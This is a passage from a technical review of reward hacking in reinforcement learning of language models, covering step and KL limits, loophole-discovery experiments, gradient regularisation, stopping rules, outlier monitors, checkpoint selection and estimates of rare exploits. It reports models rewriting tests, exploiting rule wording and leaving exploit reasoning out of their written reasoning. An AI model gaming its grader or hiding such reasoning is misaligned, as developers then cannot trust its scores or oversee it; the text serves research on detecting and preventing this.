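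The penalty may only have delayed hacking, because the final test could not reliably detect a rare exploit. If each of the three models gave one response per problem, there were 450 responses for each prompt, and finding no hacks among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. The unpenalised runs had reached a hack rate of only about half. If that rate was still rising, had started at 0.16%, and followed the group-normalised growth law, a penalty that merely halved the exploit's growth rate would have left the penalised runs near 0.7% at update 200 (own calculations). The test could then have found no hacks even though hacking was on course to become dominant with more training.

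When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 on examples of hacking in the same paper, the persona penalty did little to stop it from learning to hack. Under the prompt used in training, the model hacked 74.2% of the time with the penalty and 69.0% without it. The penalty mainly kept hacking from spreading to other prompts, where it cut the rate from 69.5% to 10.7%.

This penalty evidently does not remove an exploit once the model has learned it in the training context. The researchers suggest that the penalty works in reinforcement learning by making hacks rarer, so that training has fewer chances to sample and reinforce them. That protection could end if longer training or larger batches produced enough successful hacks. The researchers could test this by training the starting model on a few examples of the hack, then repeating the reinforcement learning with the penalty in place.

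### Defences that hardly changed what models discovered

The strongest negative result for limits is in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated settings in which a model proposes strategies under written rules such as tax or trading regulations. A simulator rewards the outcome, so a strategy can score well by following the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. After each training iteration, the system adds rules against the successful loopholes.

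In 32 settings, the researchers restored regulations as they stood before governments closed known loopholes. They measured recall, the share of those loopholes that a model rediscovered at least once during a run. To test the defences, they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three of these settings for ten iterations of six rollouts each.

| Defence | Settings | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
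| None (temperature 1.0, KL weight 0) | – | 0.70 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.5 | 0.57, 0.67, 0.70, 0.80 |
| KL weight | 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.73, 0.67, 0.73 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.63, 0.73, 0.67 |
| Reset of trained weights | every 3 steps | 0.67 |

The strongest defence was a lower sampling temperature, which is not a limit on updates. It makes the model's proposals less varied, so the model is less likely to find an uncommon loophole. Raising the KL weight 500-fold produced no trend in reward hacking.

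Even the largest difference may be noise. Judging by the recall figures, each setting probably had ten known loopholes, for a total of thirty. The drop from 0.70 to 0.57 would then mean that 17 loopholes were found instead of 21, and each recall figure would have a standard error of roughly 0.08 from chance alone (own calculations). The other defences raised or lowered the number found by one or two.

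The limits also had little to prevent in these runs, because training found only slightly more loopholes than the untrained model did. Across all 32 settings, training rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes, while the untrained model found 54% with the same number of samples. The first successful strategy in a training run already covered 44% on average, probably before the weights had changed much. Even a perfect limit on updates would not prevent the model from finding the loopholes it can find without training.

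Resetting the trained weights every three steps is close to a limit on update size, since it stops changes from accumulating beyond three steps. With resets, recall fell only from 0.70 to 0.67. But recall counts a loophole as found after a single discovery, so a limit could make a loophole much rarer in the policy without lowering recall. Liu and colleagues ask readers to interpret the negative results narrowly. The experiment shows that these defences did not stop discovery, but it does not show whether they would stop one exploit from taking over.

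In a second experiment, the researchers multiplied the reward's penalties for bad outcomes by factors from 0 to 20 in all 32 settings. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but hardly affected recall by the end of the run. A strategy that stays within the wording of the rules may seldom incur those penalties, in which case raising them barely changes its reward compared with that of honest work.

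The researchers also extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five settings. New loopholes kept accumulating, reaching between 12 and 65 per setting, although the best scores mostly came early. The growing list of rules also reduced how many of the model's proposals could earn a reward. By the last iteration, no rollout satisfied the accumulated rules in four of the settings, and 17% did in the fifth. These figures measure compliance with a changing set of rules, so they are not final hack rates in the ordinary sense. Later strategies often kept the same underlying exploit while sounding more compliant.

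### Changing where updates go

*Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a restraint on the direction of training. It derives a link between the accuracy of a reward model and the flatness of the point where training ends up, meaning how little the reward changes when the parameters shift slightly. It then steers training towards flatter regions by penalising large gradients. In its usual form, gradient regularisation maximises

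$$J(\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper reports better results than a KL penalty across several experiments with language models, including higher win rates in chat and no hacking of a model that graded mathematics answers.

The two-action model suggests why this could do more than delay an exploit. If the exploit has probability $p$ and earns $\Delta$ more than the alternative, the gradient with respect to its log-odds becomes

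$$\Delta\,p(1-p)\left(1-\lambda\Delta\,p(1-p)(1-2p)\right).$$

When $\lambda\Delta$ exceeds about 10.4, the bracket is negative over a range of probabilities. At $\lambda\Delta = 20$, the probability of a rare exploit rises to about 6% and stops there. It rises further only if something pushes it past about 40% (own derivation).

Here a step limit would help prevent reward hacking. Jumping from 6% to 40% in one update requires a KL divergence of about 0.30 nats, thirty times TRPO's usual limit. A large enough step could cross the barrier, while a policy taking small steps would keep returning to 6% (own calculation). The same barrier would hold back a rare but honest technique with the same reward advantage. This toy model treats the exploit as a single parameter, and the paper's argument concerns reward accuracy, so it is unknown whether such a barrier exists in a language model.

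The paper also considers reference resets, in which the developer periodically replaces the KL penalty's fixed reference with the current policy. It argues that resets implicitly steer training towards flatter regions, where the reward is more accurate. But if the reward stays flawed, each reset lets the exploit grow further from the level it has already reached. At a KL weight of 0.5 and a reward advantage of 1, an exploit that starts at 0.16% would settle at 1.2% under a fixed reference. If the reference is reset each time training converges, the exploit would reach 39% by the end of the third period and 83% by the end of the fourth (own calculations). Resets therefore make an anchored limit behave more like a step limit, unless moving to a flatter region also removes the advantage of cheating.

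### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares several step sizes on the same exploit until the hack rates settle. A decisive experiment could use the test-rewriting environment with three learning rates, such as the current default, a third of it and a tenth of it. Each learning rate would stay constant after a short warm-up, so that the hack rate can't level off merely because the updates shrink toward zero. The starting model, problem order, number of rollouts and all other limits would be the same in every run. The main runs would have no KL penalty, and a separate set would test the effect of adding one.

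Researchers would also need to compare runs that have learned the same amount, because a low hack rate is less impressive if the model has barely learned anything. In the experiments with persona penalties, the ordinary KL penalty produced no hacks, but honest performance improved less than a fifth as much as with GRPO (own calculation). Researchers should test each model at regular intervals on problems where it can't rewrite the tests, and compare hack rates between checkpoints with the same honest success rate.

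Researchers should also match checkpoints on total distance from the starting policy. However, learning to hack adds to that distance, so this matching could exclude the runs in which the exploit had spread furthest. One solution is to report total KL divergence but also measure it on prompts without the loophole, where most of the change in the policy should come from other learning.

Two sets of problems, one easy and one hard, would separate the three views further.

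| View | Effect of smaller steps | Effect of easier problems |
|---|---|---|
| Limits only delay | Later onset, same final hack rate | Mostly a later onset |
| Limits can protect | Lower final hack rate at equal honest skill | Not essential to the protection |
| Honest work decides | Little effect on the final hack rate | Lower final hack rate if honest work comes to pay as well or better |

The results could also be mixed. For example, if smaller steps lower the final rate of reward hacking only on easy problems, the limit probably helps by giving the model time to learn honest solutions. If they lower it on hard problems too, competition from honest solutions can't be the whole explanation.

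A run should end only when its hack rate has stayed level for a long time relative to the expected onset. If hacking takes over at step 100 with the default learning rate, and a lower rate only delays it, the expected onset at a tenth of the default rate is around step 1,000. A run of 1,000 steps without hacking would therefore be weak evidence of prevention, and one of 5,000 steps would be much stronger. The researchers should also sample enough responses to detect a rare exploit. With a hack rate of 0.1%, they need about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one hack (own calculation).

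If a run ends without reward hacking, its onset should be recorded as later than the last step. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a trial, handles such data without assigning those runs a made-up onset. It can estimate the median onset if six of ten runs begin hacking, but gives only a lower bound if none do.

Ten seeds at each of the three learning rates, with runs of 500, 1,500 and 5,000 steps respectively, would require 70,000 training steps for one set of problems, slightly fewer than the 75,399 in Deng and colleagues' whole collection. At their average GPU time per step, this would take about 3,900 GPU-hours on the 0.6-billion-parameter model or 17,800 on the 4-billion-parameter one, and a second set of problems would double both figures (own calculations). It would be sensible to start with the smaller model, since reward hacking also occurs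 in its runs and the slowest learning rate accounts for more than 70% of the steps.

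## Whether early stopping and checkpoint selection can use the delay

If the delay outlasts the training run, a developer does not need to know whether a limit on update size prevents reward hacking or only delays it. If an exploit would take over at step 1,000 and training ends at step 300, the finished model is the same in both cases. Since every training run ends, this is a reasonable practical reply to the view that limits only delay reward hacking.

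A developer can use the delay only if they know when to stop training. The proxy reward keeps rising as hacking spreads, so they need a signal that does not depend on it and that appears before the exploit is common. By then, the model must also have learned to solve enough problems honestly to be worth keeping. In Wu and Tang's runs, the honest phase ended around step 25, when the models still solved few problems.

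A tighter step limit does not help with that last requirement if it slows honest learning as much as it slows the exploit, but it does give the developer more updates in which to detect the exploit's rise.

### Stopping when improvement is no longer guaranteed

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule from geometry. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its action frequencies, called its occupancy measure, which Laidlaw and colleagues also used. Average reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so every reward function corresponds to a direction, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the higher its average reward. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, because no action can have a frequency below zero.

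Suppose the proxy and the true reward point in directions less than 90 degrees apart. Training that starts inside the solid first moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward. When the policy reaches a face, it can't go straight on, so it slides along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. It turns again at later faces, and the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next.

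The developer doesn't know the direction of the true reward, but may be able to say that it lies within some angle $\theta$ of the proxy. Let $\mu_i$ be the occupancy measure of policy $\pi_i$, and let $G$ be the largest proxy gain per unit of distance in any direction. The rule is to stop at the first policy for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \mu_{i+1} - \mu_i \rVert} < G\sin\theta.$$

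The rule stops training when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below a threshold set by the angle $\theta$. The threshold is half the maximum gain per unit of distance when $\theta$ is 30 degrees, and 87% of it at 60 degrees. Any step below the threshold lowers at least one true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy, and steps above it lower none. The rule discards the failing step and keeps the policy from before it, so taking smaller steps between checks loses less progress.

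Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grid mazes and randomly generated decision problems. They increased optimisation by making the policy less random, not by training for longer. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, but never fell when the rule was used.

The average loss of true reward from stopping ranged from about 10% in the random problems to 44% in a task where the agent had to avoid a cliff. The median loss in the random problems was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs lost a great deal. Stopping was worthwhile when the drop it avoided was large. Among runs with a drop, the researchers' fitted line puts the break-even point at a drop of about 21% of the full range of true reward (own calculation), although the line explains less than a quarter of the variation.

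A coding problem shows why the rule is so cautious. Suppose the outcome can be an honest pass, a hack or a failure, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for either kind of pass. The proxy and the true reward are 60 degrees apart. If hacks rise by ten percentage points while honest passes fall by one and failures by nine, the proxy gain per unit of distance is about 82% of its maximum, and the rule stops training. But it also stops training if honest passes rise by ten points while hacks fall by one and failures by nine, because the proxy gain and the distance are the same in both cases (own calculations).

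The rule therefore uses no information about the true reward except $\theta$. If the real angle is larger than the developer assumed, the guarantee fails, and the stopped policy can be as bad as one trained without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the accuracy of the method that produced the reward. Such an estimate would not account for an undiscovered loophole. Assuming a very large angle to be cautious is little use either. If each possible program counts as a separate outcome, most programs fail, and hacks outnumber correct programs by 99 to 1, the angle is about 84 degrees. The rule then stops training once the proxy gain per unit of distance is 0.5% below its maximum (own calculation).

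The method is also harder to apply to language models, because estimating occupancy measures from rollouts takes a lot of compute and the estimates are noisy. The stopping threshold might be more useful as a warning than as a final stop. Karwowski and colleagues propose that a developer could train up to the threshold, collect more information about the true reward, and then continue with a smaller angle.

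### Stopping when responses become outliers

A learned reward model could provide another signal. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called InfoRM to compress each response into a short list of numbers. The training objective favours numbers that predict human preferences and penalises other information about the response. In this compressed space, hacked responses lay far from the starting model's responses, while ordinary responses from the trained model stayed close to them.

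To detect hacking, the researchers first record the average $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the starting model's compressed responses. For each new response $s$, they calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$D^2 = (s-m)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-m),$$

which counts a deviation as larger if the starting model's responses rarely vary in that direction. If those responses follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, so each distance has a known probability of arising by chance. The researchers flag responses whose probability is below 1%. The share of flagged responses is their measure of how severe hacking has become, and they propose using it to stop training early.

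By design, the test flags about 1% of normal responses, or about 5 in a sample of 500, give or take 2. If 2% of responses were hacks and all of them were outliers, the test would flag about 15 (own calculations). A developer could therefore notice hacking long before it reached half of rollouts, if hacks are outliers.

In Miao and colleagues' runs with standard reward models, the share of outliers stayed low at first, then rose sharply when hacked responses appeared. This measure therefore detects hacking that has begun but does not predict it.

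The signal is also only partly independent of the proxy. The compressed numbers come from the reward model that sets the reward, so a hack might not stand out if the model represents it much like a good response. In the compressed space of an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacks. The signal is unavailable when the reward comes from a program that runs tests, because such a program has no compressed space.

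Miao and colleagues also turned the distance into a penalty, which is an anchored limit rather than early stopping, and compared it with a KL penalty, using InfoRM in both cases. GPT-4 judged the comparisons across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On prompts that test helpfulness, the new penalty won 51–62% of comparisons and lost 13–17%. On prompts that test harmlessness, it won 30–33% and lost 24–28%. Its advantage thus nearly disappeared on the harmlessness prompts, where hacking was more common and protection mattered most. The large gains on helpfulness probably came from letting the model learn more, as the researchers suggest.

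### Ten runs stopped at the 20th percentile

A developer can also choose the stopping point before training begins. Deng and colleagues use their simulator to predict the 20th percentile of onset, which they call a conservative estimate of how long training can last before hacking dominates. By definition, 20% of runs reach onset by that point.

If a developer stops a single run exactly at the 20th percentile, there is a one-in-five chance that at least half of its rollouts are hacks, assuming hacking has not receded. If ten independent runs are stopped there, the expected number past onset is two, and the chance that none has passed it is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. To have a 90% chance that all ten are still below the threshold, the developer would have to stop at about the first percentile (own calculations). Ten reference runs are too few to locate that percentile, and a simulator fitted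 to them may be least reliable at such extremes.

Onset here means that half of rollouts contain hacks, so a run may have a high hack rate before onset. Suppose ten runs have invented onsets at steps 70, 80, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 120, 130 and 150, and training stops at step 85. The first two have passed onset. If each run started with hacks in 0.16% of rollouts and followed the group-normalised growth law, the other eight would have hack rates of about 22%, 10%, 6%, 4%, 3%, 2%, 1.3% and 0.8% (own calculations). Only the last run would be acceptable to a developer who wants hacks in less than 1% of rollouts.

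Errors in the prediction add to the risk. Deng and colleagues score predictions with a loss that weights overestimates four times as heavily as underestimates. The simulator's average loss of 7.9% could come from overestimating the 20th percentile by about 10% or from underestimating it by about 39%. If onsets follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 steps and a standard deviation of 20, then with a 10% overestimate, about a third of runs have passed onset by the stopping point (own calculations).

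The simulator was hardly better at this than a sample of real runs. Excluding the set-up with zero error, its average loss was 9.0%, compared with 9.5% for an estimate from five real runs, and it did better in four of the seven remaining set-ups (own calculations). But it takes far less compute than five runs of the larger model, so it can still be useful for a first plan. A developer would then need to check hack rates during training and stop earlier if they rise.

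Stopping later does not necessarily bring much more honest learning. In Deng and colleagues' work, curricula that nearly doubled the time before reward hacking began produced only slightly more correct solutions during that time.

### Choosing among saved checkpoints

A developer who can't predict when to stop training can train past that point, save checkpoints along the way and pick the best one afterwards. The developer then has to decide how to compare the checkpoints. The invented example below shows how the choice of test can determine which checkpoint is picked.

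| Step | Honest passes | Hacks | Proxy score | Score on a secure test | Score on a test that misses half of hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 2% | 42% | 40% | 41% |
| 150 | 30% | 30% | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| 200 | 10% | 80% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy score gives step 200, the worst one. Testing on new problems doesn't help if the grader is the same, since a model that has learned to rewrite tests can rewrite the new ones too. A partly repaired grader can fail just as badly. The test in the last column catches half of the hacks, but step 200 still scores highest. For step 100 to score highest, the test would have to catch at least about 64% of them (own calculation).

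The training run that Beigi and colleagues studied in most detail shows the same pattern. The 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the complete tests, which training never used, peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%, while its pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%. Selecting the checkpoint with the highest pass rate on the flawed tests would therefore have given a pass rate on the complete tests about 37 percentage points below the peak (own calculation).

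Waiting for visible hacking before stopping can also leave a developer with a model well past its best. Beigi and colleagues date sustained hacking from step 164, when at least a quarter of solutions were hacks in two consecutive evaluations. The pass rate on the complete tests had peaked about 64 steps earlier. In between, the model wrote more solutions that passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete ones. The paper's definition does not count these as hacks, but they are worse programs. Gao and colleagues' policies also declined gradually after their peak.

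Selecting a checkpoint by its score is also a form of optimisation, and limits on update size do not restrain it. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each passes 40% of problems. On a test of 150 problems, each measured score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to pass about 47% (own calculation). The chosen checkpoint is no worse than the others, but its score is inflated, so a developer who compares it with an older model may see progress that did not happen. Checkpoints from one run are tested on the same problems and behave similarly, which usually makes the inflation smaller.

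The bigger danger is that some checkpoints exploit the selection test. Suppose that 5% of candidate models, from many separate runs, have a habit that wrongly earns a very high score on this test. If a developer draws 20 candidates at random, the best-scoring one will have the habit 64% of the time (own calculation). Clipping and KL penalties do not prevent this, because the selection happens after training. To limit it, a developer can compare fewer candidates, choose among them with one test, and confirm the choice with another that was not used in training or selection.

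### What a model has learned before it hacks

Even a well-chosen checkpoint from before reward hacking begins may differ from a model never trained on the flawed reward. Beigi and colleagues tracked three abilities during training: judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it, and explaining how it could pass without solving the task. They asked the model about solutions it had just written, had two other language models score the answers, and recorded when each ability crossed a fixed threshold.

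Correctness judgements crossed the threshold at about step 27, predictions about the tests at step 47 and reasoning about exploits at step 103. Sustained hacking followed at step 164. A checkpoint from step 120 would therefore look fairly honest in its behaviour but could explain how to cheat. The model's written reasoning during training left out about a third of the exploit reasoning that direct questions brought out.

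These abilities aren't misbehaviour in themselves. A good code reviewer also needs to know when a program is wrong and what a weak test would miss, and training on code might teach this without any loophole. The early rise in correctness judgements is therefore weak evidence of a problem. All three abilities together were more informative. Beigi and colleagues calculated the share of a fixed set of hacks for which the model scored at least 4 out of 5 on every ability. Sustained hacking began about 40 steps after this share reached about 35%, and about 20 steps after it reached 55%.

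The combined score also helped predict later hacking when added to the current hack rate. Checkpoints with hacks in fewer than 5% of solutions but a high combined score averaged a 37% hack rate twenty steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that already had a hack rate of 15–30% but a low score. A developer who looked only at the current hack rate would have wrongly expected more hacking from the second group.

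This makes the score a plausible trigger for early stopping. In this model, a rule that fired when exploit reasoning crossed its threshold would have stopped training at step 103, close to the peak in real performance. But the researchers call their alarm level for the combined score descriptive, and nobody has shown that a level fixed in advance works on other models. The questions are also based on three kinds of known hack. Developers can usually repair some of the loopholes they know about, and nobody would have written questions for an unknown one.

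The abilities persisted after hacking became rare. At about step 180, when 40% of solutions contained hacks, the researchers copied the model and continued training one copy on the complete tests. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the combined score stayed at about 73%. A low hack rate after corrective training therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to exploit the old tests. Random rewards, by contrast, lowered the score over 70 steps from 74% towards about 15%, its level in the early, honest model.

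There is some evidence that this ability contributes to hacking. When the researchers suppressed the patterns of internal activity associated with the three abilities, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, and coding accuracy without a flawed grader fell only from 61% to 59%. Ordinary failures also increased, and the researchers do not present the method as a clean remedy.

### Estimating exploits too rare to observe

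Before reward hacking begins, a developer might want to know how rare the exploit is. Estimating the rate of a very rare exploit by direct sampling takes a great many samples, so researchers at EleutherAI tried importance sampling, which makes the exploit more common in the samples and then corrects the estimate accordingly.

They started from a copy of the model and fine-tuned it on exploitative solutions without any reasoning. They then let this "donor" write its own reasoning, and gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model to continue. If $y_i$ is such an opening, $p(y_i)$ is its probability under the original model, $q(y_i)$ is its probability under the donor, and $E_i$ is 1 if the continuation ends in an exploit and 0 if not, the estimate from $n$ attempts at one problem is

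$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

Suppose the original model would write a particular opening once in a million attempts, and the donor would write it once in a hundred. If that opening leads to an exploit, it counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit (own example). The method is unbiased in theory, but in practice it gives a low estimate if the donor rarely writes the openings that most often lead the original model to an exploit.

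The researchers tested it on the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Teaching the model to hack with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning made the learning curve more predictable. The table compares the estimates with exploit rates from direct sampling.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
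| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low, and the estimate at checkpoint 76 is an impossible probability. The measured rate at the first checkpoint rests on only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but even allowing for sampling error, the first estimate is thousands of times too low (own calculation). A developer who trusted that estimate would expect about 0.003 hacks in a million rollouts, while the measured rate implies about 290 (own calculation).

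The early failures occurred because the donor's openings led the model towards deliberate exploits, while most early exploits looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of successful exploits came from reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with only 16.7% at checkpoint 44. A reward would reinforce accidental exploits just as much as deliberate ones, so they matter to a developer trying to predict onset.

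The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The researchers used the first two or three checkpoints to predict whether a given type of exploit would later appear in more than 10% of attempts. Their ranking separated all six cases where it did from all ten where it did not, and predictions based on openings written by unrelated models were less accurate. But most of the negative cases came from models that the researchers had trained on data without exploits. Telling those cases apart from the positive ones is much easier than predicting which exploits will emerge in one reinforcement learning run, and EleutherAI itself doubts that the test was realistic. For now, a rising estimate is a reason to look more closely, but a low estimate is not evidence of safety.

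### Resuming from a stopped checkpoint

Developers seldom train a model only once. They add new tasks, or another team continues training from the saved weights. No published experiment appears to have resumed training from a checkpoint saved before hacking began and measured how soon hacking takes over.

The growth laws predict that stopping and later resuming training with the same reward does not restart the delay. If hacking would have taken over at step 100 and the developer stops at step 80, about 3.6% of rollouts already contain the exploit under the group-normalised law with the usual starting rate. If training then resumes with the same reward, hacking takes over after 20 more steps (own calculations).

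A new learning-rate schedule can shorten the remaining time further. A 200-step run whose rate decays to zero along a cosine curve makes about as much progress as 100 steps at the full rate. If the exploit needs 110 full-rate steps to take over, the run ends before onset, with hacks in about one rollout in eight. Restarting at the full rate then brings onset after 10 more steps (own calculations). Using the stopped checkpoint as the new reference for a KL penalty would also weaken the penalty, as the reference resets described earlier do.

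The closest evidence comes from Beigi and colleagues, though their model had already started hacking. They trained it on the complete tests for 80 steps, which reduced its hack rate to 3%, and then returned it to the flawed tests. Sustained hacking came back in 22 steps, compared with 164 when training started from the original model.

They read this speed as consistent with the model having kept its knowledge of the flaws, but a higher starting rate could also explain it. Under the group-normalised law, a model that goes from 3% to 25% in 22 steps would take 164 steps to reach 25% if it started at about 0.09% (own calculation). That starting rate is plausible for the untrained model. To separate the two explanations, researchers could match the hack rates of a previously exposed model and a fresh one, then train both on the flawed tests.

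Repairing the loophole before resuming helps only if the repair is complete. In another experiment from the same checkpoint, the researchers blocked two of the three kinds of exploit and continued training. Within 60 steps, the model used the remaining kind in 49–61% of its solutions, depending on which one was left open. A model stopped before the onset of reward hacking might switch less readily, since it would have had less practice at exploiting loopholes.

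Until someone tests this directly, it is safer to assume that exposure to a flawed reward accumulates across runs. A developer who resumes from a saved checkpoint should include the earlier training when estimating when reward hacking will begin, and should measure the hack rate on a large sample before the first new update.
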